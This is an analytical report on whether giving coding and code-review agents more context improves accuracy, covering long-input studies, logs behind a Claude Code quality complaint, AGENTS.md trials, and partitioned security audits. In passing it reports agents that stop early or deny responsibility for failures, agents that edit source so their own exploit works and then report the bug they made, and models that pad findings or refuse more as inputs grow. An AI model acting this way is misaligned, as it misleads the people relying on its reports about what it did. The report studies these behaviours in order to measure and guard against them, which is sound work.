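The measurements are less stable than their scale (172 billion tokens) suggests. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), a smaller study that used the same method two months earlier, Qwen3 Next 80B invented 40.9% of such answers at 32,000 tokens and 9.6% at 128,000. In the later study, the same model's rate rose from 7.0% to 8.0%.

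Newer models failed differently in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). Eliav wrote an encyclopedia of a fictional universe and asked five models about details it did not give. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read up to about 512,000 tokens of it, and the other three read up to 128,000. No model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts.

The models did decline to answer more often as the input grew. When a question contained a false figure and asked for confirmation, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 15% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from zero to 90% by 128,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 found nearly all the facts that were present, but at 512,000 it found only 67% to 87%, depending on how Eliav had formatted the text. Eliav points out that a model that declines every question never invents an answer, so the absence of invented answers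 does not prove that the models checked for the missing detail.

Longer input led these models to miss information or refuse to answer rather than make false statements, as it mostly had with the Claude models in *Context Rot*. Newer or larger models don't fully explain the difference from Roig's results. Eliav's two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, invented nothing at 128,000 tokens, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Roig's study invented 35% of such answers. The instructions and the style of question probably explain some of the gap.

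Neither study used code. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) did, and found that models wrote less complete comments as files grew. Adding a design document to the code improved the comments, but adding a diagram of the code's grammar as well made them worse. As in the other two studies, longer input mainly led models to leave things out, and the kind of text added mattered.

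### Security reviews, where missing context also causes false alarms

Many security faults involve two functions that each look harmless alone. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes one in libgit2, a library for working with code repositories. One function could report success while returning an empty result, and another used the result without checking it, so a reader had to see both to be sure there was a fault.

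In one experiment, giving models the connected functions did not help them recognise vulnerable ones. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 73.8% of 237 vulnerable functions when given each one alone, but 54.0% when also given the functions it calls. GPT-5 Mini fell from 87.8% to 77.0% when given the callers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 97% and 99%, and Gemini 3 Flash fell by a few points, which could be due to chance.

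But every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that labeled all code "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. Haiku's result may reflect a tendency to flag code more than an understanding of it. The experiment measured only missed problems, so it couldn't show whether the surrounding code reduced false alarms on safe functions.

Other evidence suggests that reading more code can help. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traced the causes of 5,896 false alarms. In 861 of them (15%), the tool stopped following the chain of connected functions too early, as when a reviewer flags a possible empty time zone without reading the file that rules it out. But 63% came from misclassifying what a point in the program does, which is closer to misdescribing the code, and reading more code would not obviously fix that.

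Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested more recent models on a working product whose faults were not public. They compared a bare request to look for vulnerabilities with detailed instructions plus a map of how the functions connect. The instructions and map together raised the severity-weighted yield of confirmed faults by 86% for the small model Gemma 4 31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer 2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate of false reports fell, however. Because the instructions changed along with the context, the map may account for only part of the improvement.

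The strongest evidence for covering everything comes from *Antaeus* (2026), a system that examines every function under consideration together with relevant code from the rest of the repository. Using Claude Opus 4.7, it found 20 of 35 known vulnerabilities, compared with 13 for the best alternative. It found a confirmed vulnerability again in more than 85% of repeated runs, compared with less than 60% for agents that chose what to inspect. It also raised more false alarms than those agents, at least partly because it examined more code. Because Antaeus reads the code in parts, these results support examining all of it but aren't evidence for putting it all in one prompt.

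### How far the code evidence reaches

The evidence that added code reduced errors was strongest when that code answered a question raised by the code under review, such as what a caller does with an empty result. Added code was nearly useless when a search selected it because it resembled the change, and probably harmful when it was an old copy of the same function or left less room for the diff. None of these effects required a long prompt. The document studies found a separate risk above 100,000 tokens, where many open-weight models from 2025 sometimes invented information and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes refused to answer or missed facts.

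It is still an open question whether seeing the rest of a repository makes a current model's review comments on a change more or less truthful. No review experiment gave a model every changed file in full, let alone a whole repository, and compared its false statements with those it made from the diff alone. *SWE-PRBench* came closest, but it did not report fabrication rates for each setting. None of the experiments counted misdescriptions separately, although these are the errors most likely to increase if extra text interferes with the model's reading of code it already has. The newest models in the two review benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are also well behind those of late 2026.

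## What happens when working agents read less or are told to read more

Benchmarks set an agent one task at a time, so they cannot show how its reading habits change over weeks of real work, or whether its work gets worse when they do. The best-known record of such a change is a complaint that Stella Laurenzo filed on April 2, 2026, as issue 42796 on the GitHub page of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Laurenzo is senior director of AI at AMD, a chip company, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. In the issue's title, quoted in *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. Fortune (2026) reported that several other heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

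### Fewer reads and more edits

The evidence behind the complaint comes from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which analyzes logs from Ben Vanik's agents, which worked on compilers and graphics drivers. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models the complaint is about, wrote the text from his data. The logs cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

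| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Share of all edits | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 72 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 3,476 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 5,028 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

In the first period, an agent typically read the file it was going to change, read related files and tests, searched for other uses of the code, and then made a small edit. By March, it often read only the file it was changing, or didn't read even that file. A broader ratio of research steps to changes also fell, from 8.7 to 2.8, so text searches had probably not replaced the missing reads.

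Reads per edit fell more because edits rose than because reads dropped. Edits went from 7.1% to 15.4% of all tool calls, while reads went from 46.5% to 31.0%. The fall is therefore not clear evidence that agents prepared less, since failed work also produces edits. If an agent breaks something and then patches the same file three more times, its reads per edit go down even if it prepared the first attempt carefully. The share of edits made to unread files is a more reliable measure, because repeated patches to a file the agent had just read would lower it. That share rose more than fivefold.

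In Vanik's examples, an agent that had not read core/clock.py might insert a new function between the time-conversion function and the comment that explains it, so that the comment seems to describe the wrong code. It might also write a second version of a helper defined further down the file. The project's tests would probably pass in both cases.

The evidence that quality fell is also mixed. The rise in interruptions is persuasive, since users normally interrupt an agent when they see it do something wrong. A script that caught agents stopping early or denying responsibility for a failure fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. That count is weaker evidence, because Vanik added phrases to the script in response to particular incidents, and the script may not have existed in the earlier period.

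### What else changed in those weeks

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied to the issue within days and pointed to two changes that would have affected how much the model thinks before acting. Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes, one of which Cherny had named. The table compares the dates of all four changes with the dates of Vanik's logs.

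| Change to Claude Code | In force | Overlap with the logs |
|---|---|---|
| With Opus 4.6, the model decides how long to think on each turn | From February 9 | All but the first ten days |
| The default reasoning effort drops from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The last four weeks |
| A fault keeps deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that have been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The last week |
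| A new instruction limits the length of the agent's messages | April 16 to 20 | None |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much work the model puts into a request. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that it controls how many files the model reads and how many tools it uses, as well as how long it thinks. Lowering it would therefore reduce reading and weaken reasoning at the same time, so reads and quality would fall together even if reading fewer files did no harm.

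However, the timing doesn't fit the change in the default effort setting very well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the default changed. Laurenzo also replied that her team had been running at maximum effort for some time without improvement, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. Anthropic's other two causes began after March 23, so they can't explain anything in the first table, though they may well explain other users' complaints in April.

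The arrival of Opus 4.6 matches the dates better. It came ten days into the 14-day baseline, so much of the "good" period probably reflects an older model. But another user's logs don't show the new model doing less work in general. Across the 2,837 tasks in *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026), Opus 4.6 made 44% more tool calls per task than Opus 4.5.

Vanik attributes the problem to reduced thinking. He estimates that the typical length of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, and he treats the missing reads as one of several symptoms. Cherny found some support for this in another user's sessions, all of which ran at high effort. He reported that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, and was right on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Anthropic's later account does not list this among its causes. If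 shallow thinking caused both the skipped files and the bad code, forcing the agent to open the files would have fixed only the first.

The March 26 fault shows that an agent's work can get worse even when no code is lost from its context. The fault removed the agent's record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, which are easy to mistake for a failure to read the code.

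Vanik's work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In early March he moved to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. The percentages in the first table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third, so the baseline is small and comes from a different kind of work. Subagents made 26% of March's requests to the model. When a subagent reads a file and the lead agent edits it, the lead agent's log can show an edit with no read before it.

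The February records also appear incomplete. They contain 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally leads to at least one request. So Vanik's most widely repeated comparison, an 80-fold rise in requests between February and March for about the same number of prompts, is unreliable. The counts of unread edits don't depend on that comparison, but the missing records could have made the baseline look better or worse than it was.

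The logs are good evidence that this team's agents increasingly edited files they had not recently read, and that the people supervising them stepped in more often. They can't establish how much of the trouble came from the skipped reading. Separating the effects of reading from those of thinking would require a test that keeps the model, effort and tasks the same and changes only whether the agent has to open a file before editing it.

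### Instruction files that made agents explore more

Telling agents to read more may not be enough, judging from Vanik's logs. After March 8 the word "read" appeared 46% more often in the user's prompts, which the analysis attributes to corrections such as telling the agent to read the file first. Reads per edit still fell from 2.2 in the week of March 9 to 1.6 in the week of March 30. The agents also broke rules on naming and comments that they had earlier followed, even though they had more than 5,000 words of project rules in their context.

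Standing instructions of this sort are usually kept in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. These files typically describe the project, its tools and how to run its tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help, and is the nearest thing to a controlled trial of instructions that make an agent more thorough.

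The researchers used SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. They tested four models, each in its maker's coding agent, with no instruction file and with one that the agent's model had generated beforehand. They also ran the new tasks with the developers' files. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent resolved.

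| Agent's model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
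| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly. The largest changes were for Qwen3-Coder, which solved 11 more tasks with the developers' files, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 11 fewer with generated files. But the success rate was about four points higher on average with developers' files than with generated ones, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time.

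The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With either kind of file, they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Generated files raised costs by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files added about 19% across the four models, though for GPT-5.2 the average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54.

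Some of the extra activity was wasted. GPT-5.1 mini often ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the full text was already in its context. The descriptions of the project also didn't help agents find files faster. On average, agents took at least as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with the descriptions as without them.

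Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one topic at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. On the new tasks, removing the material on testing cut the cost from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, and the success rate fell from 68.1% to 66.7%, a loss of two tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it cut the cost by 16%, and the success rate rose by three points. The guidance on testing reliably raised the cost, but its effect on correctness was too small to detect.

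The files contained many things besides encouragement to explore, so extra reading might have helped while extra rules got in the way, with no net effect. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens when it had a file, which is consistent with more rules making a task harder. The experiment also ran each agent only once per task and counted only passing tests, so it could have missed a gain of a few points or an improvement in the code's style and safety.

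*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The agents received the instruction file on every turn, topic files they could choose to open, or neither. Across the three conditions, Claude passed 53% to 56% of its runs and GPT-5.5 passed 53% to 59%. The result rules out very little, because with at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed even a true difference of 30 points almost half the time.

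His inspection of near misses is more useful. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it had the rule it needed to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. In both cases the agent had the facts but made a poor design, so there was no missing fact for an instruction file to supply.

One instruction did seem to save time, by making an agent run the full test suite less often. A project's file warned that the suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran it 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file always in context, and 1.7 times with the topic files. It finished about 24% sooner in both cases with the warning. This result comes from only five tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

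### An index that agents always had in view

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, reported a much more favourable result in January 2026. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, its engineers asked agents to write code using Next.js 16 features too new to appear in the models' training data. Without documentation, the agents passed 53% of the tasks.

The engineers first packaged the documentation as a "skill", a bundle that an agent can choose to open. The pass rate stayed at 53%, and in 56% of cases the agent never opened the skill. An explicit instruction to use it raised the rate to 79%. The engineers then put an index of the documentation into AGENTS.md, which kept the index in the context on every turn, and the agents passed every task.

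The engineers loaded only an index of the documentation, so this result doesn't support loading everything. The index was a compressed list of file names, 8 kilobytes long, or about 2,000 tokens. The agent still had to choose which files to open, but it no longer had to decide whether documentation existed and might be worth consulting. The index is closer to the map of callers in *RECUBE*, which also improved results by showing the agent where to look.

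The test has the weaknesses of a company's study of its own product. Vercel chose the tasks, revised them during the project and recommends its own installer at the end. It does not give the number of tasks, but every pass rate it reports matches a whole number out of 19. If there were 19 tasks, the difference between 79% and 100% would be four tasks.

Vercel's result is still compatible with the academic one. Vercel's agents lacked specific facts that skill could not replace, while the generated files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues mostly repeated what an agent could find in the project. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. Text seems to help when it contains information the model needs and would otherwise lack.

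Vercel's engineers also found that the wording of an instruction to read can change its effect. When they told the agent that it "MUST invoke" the skill, it read the documentation first, copied the patterns there and neglected the project. In the one case they reported, it wrote a correct page but missed a required change to the settings file. When told to explore the project first and then open the documentation, it made both changes.

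### The gap between an unread file and an unread repository

None of these experiments compared agents told to read whole files, or every file, with agents free to choose what to read. The 2024 SWE-agent test comes closest, but its whole-file viewer displayed the same file repeatedly, which differs from requiring agents to read the file once before editing it.

Broad reading may have mattered in one case Anthropic describes. The March 26 fault, which arose from an interaction between three parts of the company's software, had passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later reran its review tool on the changes responsible and supplied the other repositories needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not, so the extra code alone was not enough. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the fault without it. The company has since begun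 giving its review tool access to additional repositories.

The agents that Laurenzo and Vanik were happy with did not read whole codebases. At 6.6 reads per edit, an agent making one edit in each of 4.3 files, the average that Kovrigin and colleagues found for a change, would make about 28 reads. Even if it never read the same file twice, it would read less than 3% of the 1,055 files in their average repository. The logs compare careful and careless targeted searches, so they don't support the common reading of Laurenzo's complaint as an argument for reading everything.

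Having the agent read each file before editing it would also take far fewer tokens than loading the whole repository. Reading the whole file before each of the 5,028 unread edits of March 8 to 23 would have added 6.5 million tokens of new text, at 1,300 tokens a file. Files in a compiler may be ten times longer, which would raise the total to 65 million, or 0.3% of the 20.5 billion input tokens that Vanik counted for March. Later steps would send some of that text again, but the total would stay modest. Loading a repository of 1.4 million tokens once in each of the 6,852 sessions would take 9.6 billion tokens, not counting text sent again, and would overflow a million-token window every time.

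## Writing oversight rules that require thoroughness

Suppose the company with the billing software adopts the rule "the model must read the entire codebase before it approves a change". The manager who wrote it probably wants the model to find all the code that a change affects, and to make no claims that the code doesn't support. She probably also wants a record she can check afterwards. Loading the whole repository guarantees none of this, since a model with every line in its context can still miss due_date or misdescribe invoice_date.

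### What a log of opened files proves

The obvious way to enforce the rule is to check that the agent's log names every file. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how useful such a log is. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contains a bug that people found and fixed, either during the original review or later. Agents reviewed the changes with access to the whole repository and without knowing that there was a bug. The table shows how far the reviews by six leading models got, assuming that every review that commented on the faulty file had also opened it.

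| Outcome | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Never opened the file with the bug | 4.4% |
| Opened the file but made no comment on it | 15.4% |
| Commented on the file but did not identify the bug | 24.0% |
| Identified the bug | 56.2% |

Forcing the agents to open the faulty file could have helped in at most 4.4% of the reviews. In another 39%, the agent missed the bug even though the log would have shown that it opened the right file. Agents in *ContextBench* similarly opened needed code and then left it out of their final lists. Even Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the six, identified only 75% of the bugs. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may do better, but their logs would still prove only that they opened the files.

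Opening other files might have helped with some of the missed bugs. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when it depended on other code, project knowledge or running the program. But in other cases the agents accepted what they had read. All the models approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, because a code comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 cited the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

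Asking for thoroughness can still help, though not necessarily by making a model read more. The default review instructions favoured a few important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a comprehensive list instead, the share of bugs in its top five comments rose from 57% to 63%. The model read about a quarter less, so the improvement probably came from reporting possible bugs that it would otherwise have left out. Opus 5, which already wrote about six comments per review, did not improve. The benchmark doesn't count false comments, so the longer lists may also have contained more false alarms.

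### Clauses that could replace the rule

The manager would do better to ask directly for the work she wants. The table lists seven replacement clauses and rates the evidence that each would improve accuracy.

| Clause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Read the edited code in full, along with the code that calls it | Plausible |
| Have an ordinary program list the callers and other dependencies | Well supported for large codebases |
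| Set out the relevant code and what it does before giving a verdict | Well supported |
| Give a file and line for every claim, and have a program check them | Plausible |
| Start a fresh context for each separate part of a large job | Plausible |
| Report what nobody examined | Untested |
| Test the reviewer regularly with planted defects | Well supported as a measurement, untested as a way to improve reviews |

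The clause on setting out evidence has the most direct support. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches for the same bug and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The agent could read the repository but could not run its code. It either reasoned freely or filled in a template that required it to state what each patch changed and trace what each test would do before giving a verdict.

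In one pair, both patches shortened a year to two digits, and one called a function named `format`. With free reasoning, the agent assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the project had its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number.

The template raised accuracy on 170 difficult pairs from 78.2% to 88.8%, although the agent took 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If that was the split, the agent wrongly reported a difference 22 times without the template and 7 times with it, but it still missed 12 differences with the template, compared with 15 without. The template may therefore do less to prevent a bad approval than the overall score suggests.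 The agent also sometimes assumed what a function did, despite the instruction to trace it.

A related test compared the template with supplying more code. Given the two patches and the bug report in a single prompt, Opus 4.5 judged 86.0% of 200 new pairs correctly. Adding the full text of every modified file raised this to 87.5%, a gain of three pairs. As an agent, it scored 87.0% with free reasoning and 93.0% with the template. Having models recite the evidence had also helped in the controlled tests of long inputs, though large models gained little.

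The evidence for reading the edited code and its callers is less direct. The main examples are a failed repair by Prometheus, which had read only part of a class, and the gains from *RECUBE*'s map of callers. But no experiment has compared agents required to read callers with agents free to choose. In the billing software, a reviewer of invoice_date would have to read all of core/clock.py, where due_date has the same fault, and billing/export.py under this clause.

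An ordinary program should compile the list of callers, as Sourcegraph's index did when it raised scores in large codebases. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a similar tool that can find every reference to a function and trace chains of calls. The tool works only after the user installs a plugin for the programming language, and it is unavailable in cloud sessions.

The rule should also say whether a script or the model runs the program. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the company's security agents had access to Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns, but never used it in a month of runs. If a script runs the tool and puts the results in the reviewer's context, the check doesn't depend on the model choosing to run it.

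If each claim cites a file and line, a program can confirm that the file exists and that the quoted text is there. Anthropic's Claude Security already attaches a file path and line range to each finding, linked to the source. Such a check would catch invented code and some misdescriptions, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real line, as in the Elasticsearch case.

The evidence must also come from code that the agent could not alter. Cloudflare found that an agent sometimes edits the source to make its own attack work, then reports the bug it created. Its system therefore runs each demonstration against an untouched copy. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which a separate program applies fixed rules to accept or reject the agent's evidence. The program must reproduce an observation itself before it can count as proof of a fault.

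Fresh contexts avoid the losses that come with very long inputs, but they add hand-offs. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol assign parts of a review to subagents, the share of bugs it found fell by 3.7 points among those that human reviewers had caught and rose by 6.0 points among those they had missed. Each review cost about three and a half times as much. The benefit of splitting the work is therefore uncertain for a single change, but it is the only way to examine all of a codebase that is larger than the context window.

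No experiment has tested whether reporting unexamined code makes reviews more accurate, but such a report lets the manager see where an approval is weakest. A program can produce most of the report by listing the lines in the repository that never entered the model's context. The model can add the areas it only skimmed, as Cloudflare's agents do, and the system can then assign those areas to another agent.

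### Testing reviewers with planted defects

A published benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a reviewer will do on a particular company's code. The agents Yang and colleagues tested did up to 25.5% worse on changes from two large private codebases than on changes from open-source ones. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source code. A company can measure its own reviewer by planting known defects in copies of its software.

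*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how well agents repair faults, has a design that other teams could borrow. It uses 30 small, realistic changes to copies of ten projects. Of these changes, 25 contain planted defects and five contain none. For one kind of defect, the researcher renamed a function but left some callers using the old name. Before submitting each change, the researcher wrote its scoring rule and checked that the rule detected the defect in the new code but not in the old.

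In the billing software, renaming a function would test whether the reviewer checks the code that calls it. Copying the time-zone fault into a second function would test whether the reviewer looks for similar code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), which tracked human reviewers' eye movements, planted faults that were valid Python but behaved incorrectly, such as the use of a wrong variable. Such faults make a better test than typing errors, which ordinary tools catch.

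Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer finds 18 of 25 planted defects, its true detection rate could be from 52% to 86%. Five correct changes are also too few to measure false alarms, since a reviewer that wrongly objects to 45% of good changes would still pass all five about one time in twenty. Repeating the test every month with new defects would make both estimates more precise and might reveal a decline after a model update.

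Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. Opus 5's top five comments included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of the bugs they had missed. A good test should therefore include bugs from the company's own history, especially ones that earlier reviews missed.

### Read-before-edit rules in existing tools

Some coding tools already enforce a small part of what the manager wants. Claude Code requires Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models to read a file in the current conversation before editing it, according to Anthropic's documentation from December 2026. By default, one read returns at most 25,000 tokens. If a file is longer and the agent receives only the first page, that read does not meet the requirement.

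The rule is looser than it sounds, because viewing part of a file with a command such as grep counts as reading it. Displaying one matching line of core/clock.py is enough to permit an edit anywhere in the file. A read from hours earlier in the conversation also counts, so the rule would still have allowed some of the edits in Vanik's logs to files that agents had not recently read. Newer models can edit a file without reading it if reading it would not have needed the user's permission.

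A separate check still requires the agent to supply the exact text it wants to replace, and that text must normally appear only once in the file. This stops the agent from replacing text that isn't there, but not from writing a second copy of a helper function defined further down the file.

Other tools try to prevent edits that lose text or rely on an outdated version of it. According to Learn OpenCode's *AI's Basic Tools*, a guide to the coding agent OpenCode, the agent must read an existing file before overwriting it. *Fix stale edits (#42895)*, a change to the code editor Zed, makes the editor reject an agent's edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Claude Code may still allow such an edit if the text to be replaced matches exactly, with a note that the file contains other changes.

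These rules mainly prevent accidental damage to files. A team that wants its agents to read whole files can add a hook, a script that runs before Claude Code takes an action and can block it. The hook could block edits to any file the agent hasn't recently read in full. This would use few tokens for files of ordinary length, but its effect on the quality of edits is untested.

### When someone has to examine everything

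For an ordinary repair, reading the edited code, its callers and similar code elsewhere is usually enough. Some jobs, such as security audits and licence checks, require full coverage. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, and a single copied file can create a legal obligation even if the program rarely uses it.

Full coverage doesn't always require a language model to read every line. A program can search all the files for known licence texts and leave a model or a lawyer to judge the unclear cases. Copied code with no licence notice is harder to detect, and finding it may require comparing the codebase with public code.

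A claim that something appears nowhere in a codebase also requires checking every file. An ordinary search can do this, but its settings may exclude some files. Claude Code's search tool, for example, skips files that the project's version-control system is set to ignore. Earlier versions also reported "No files found" when the search pattern was invalid, even if the text was in the files. Anthropic has since fixed this fault.

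A reviewer who claims that something is absent from the codebase should give the exact search and the folders it covered. The reviewer should also confirm that the search works by running the same kind of search for something known to be present. Names that the program assembles at run time need a separate check, either by running the code or reading the parts that build them.

### Partitioned reading in practice

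When a model must read all of a large codebase, partitioned reading is the practical method. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used it to search for unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic started many agents, gave each one the whole project in an isolated environment, and told each to focus on a different file. The agents could run the program to test suspected vulnerabilities.

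Before the search, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants would get a 1, and a file that processes data from the internet might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another agent judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old fault that let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found this fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The search shows that the method can find serious bugs in heavily reviewed code, but it did not compare the method with a single agent that read the whole project.

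Cloudflare moved to a similar method after trying single agents. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of it before the context fills up. That would be only 100 lines, so the figure is probably rhetorical rather than measured. The company now assigns each agent one kind of attack and one area of the code, and runs about 50 agents at once.

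It keeps each agent's context below a quarter of the window, and it says an instruction to read all files would exceed that limit every time. A table records which combinations of area and attack the agents have covered, and the system creates new tasks for combinations with little coverage. It also reruns any agent that finishes without a finding, in case the agent stopped early or a tool failed.

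A rule that requires one look at every file would still leave many bugs undiscovered. In an early version of Cloudflare's system, a single run found only about half the bugs that repeated runs found, and the bugs it found tended to be the simpler ones. Cloudflare gives no overall miss rate because nobody has a full list of the bugs in its code.

The search also produces many reports that need checking. Cloudflare observes that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. By June 2026, its agents had produced 20,799 possible findings. An agent that tries to disprove each finding, and cannot add its own, left 12,057 of them standing. After adding results from another system and removing duplicates and low-risk or misdirected reports, the company had 7,245 findings for its engineers.

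People may also have to correct the model's severity ratings. In Carlini and colleagues' work, outside experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a set of 27 findings in which 14 ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high.

### Deciding what to read first

Anthropic's file ratings are a form of triage, ranking material before spending effort on it. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) tested triage on code changes at Meta. Their tool, Spotlight, picks out the few regions of a change that most need human attention. A first pass proposes regions based on the change and the contents of the modified files. A second pass keeps only those that satisfy five tests, such as whether the claim about the code is correct.

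The researchers compared Spotlight with Meta's existing AI reviewer on 208 changes with known problems. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| Measure | Existing reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Score for recognising that a change needs a comment | 0.239 | 0.582 |
| Changes where a top-five finding hit a real defect | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Tokens used | 418,000 | 85,000 |

Spotlight did better on both measures while using about a fifth of the tokens. But for nine in ten changes, none of its top five findings pointed to a known defect. It is therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but it can't safely be used to decide what to skip.

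Meta uses Spotlight partly to let authors approve some changes without waiting for a colleague. They can do this if Spotlight flags nothing and the change matches what the programmer asked for. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to such changes, but people later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The programme was not a randomised experiment, so the higher rate may reflect the kinds of change or the teams involved.

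### Three million tokens in 60 parts

Suppose a rule requires a model to read all of a codebase that has three million tokens, or 300,000 to 400,000 lines. A script divides the codebase into 60 parts of 50,000 tokens, and the model reads each part in a fresh context. Each part fills 5% of a million-token window, which leaves room for search results and reasoning.

Suppose also that there are 40 defects, each within a single part. Each pass over a part finds half the defects that earlier passes missed there, which is roughly Cloudflare's experience, and raises two false alarms. A separate checker then rejects 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real defects. Except for the one-half detection rate, these rates are invented for illustration.

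| Method | Reading passes | Real defects reported | False alarms | Reports for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no checker | 60 | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| One round with a checker | 60 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Two rounds with a checker | 120 | 27 | 24 | 51 |

At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, one round of reading costs $24 in new input, plus later steps and output. The work the checker saves people far outweighs the defects it loses. After two rounds, 13 of the 40 defects are still unreported. The true number would probably be higher, because the defects left after the first round tend to be harder to find.

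A system that reports more freely would need far more human time. Cloudflare gets about 100 initial findings from 30,000 lines and filters them to about 80. At that rate, this codebase would produce 800 to 1,100 reports after filtering. At ten minutes each, reviewing even 800 would take one person more than three weeks.

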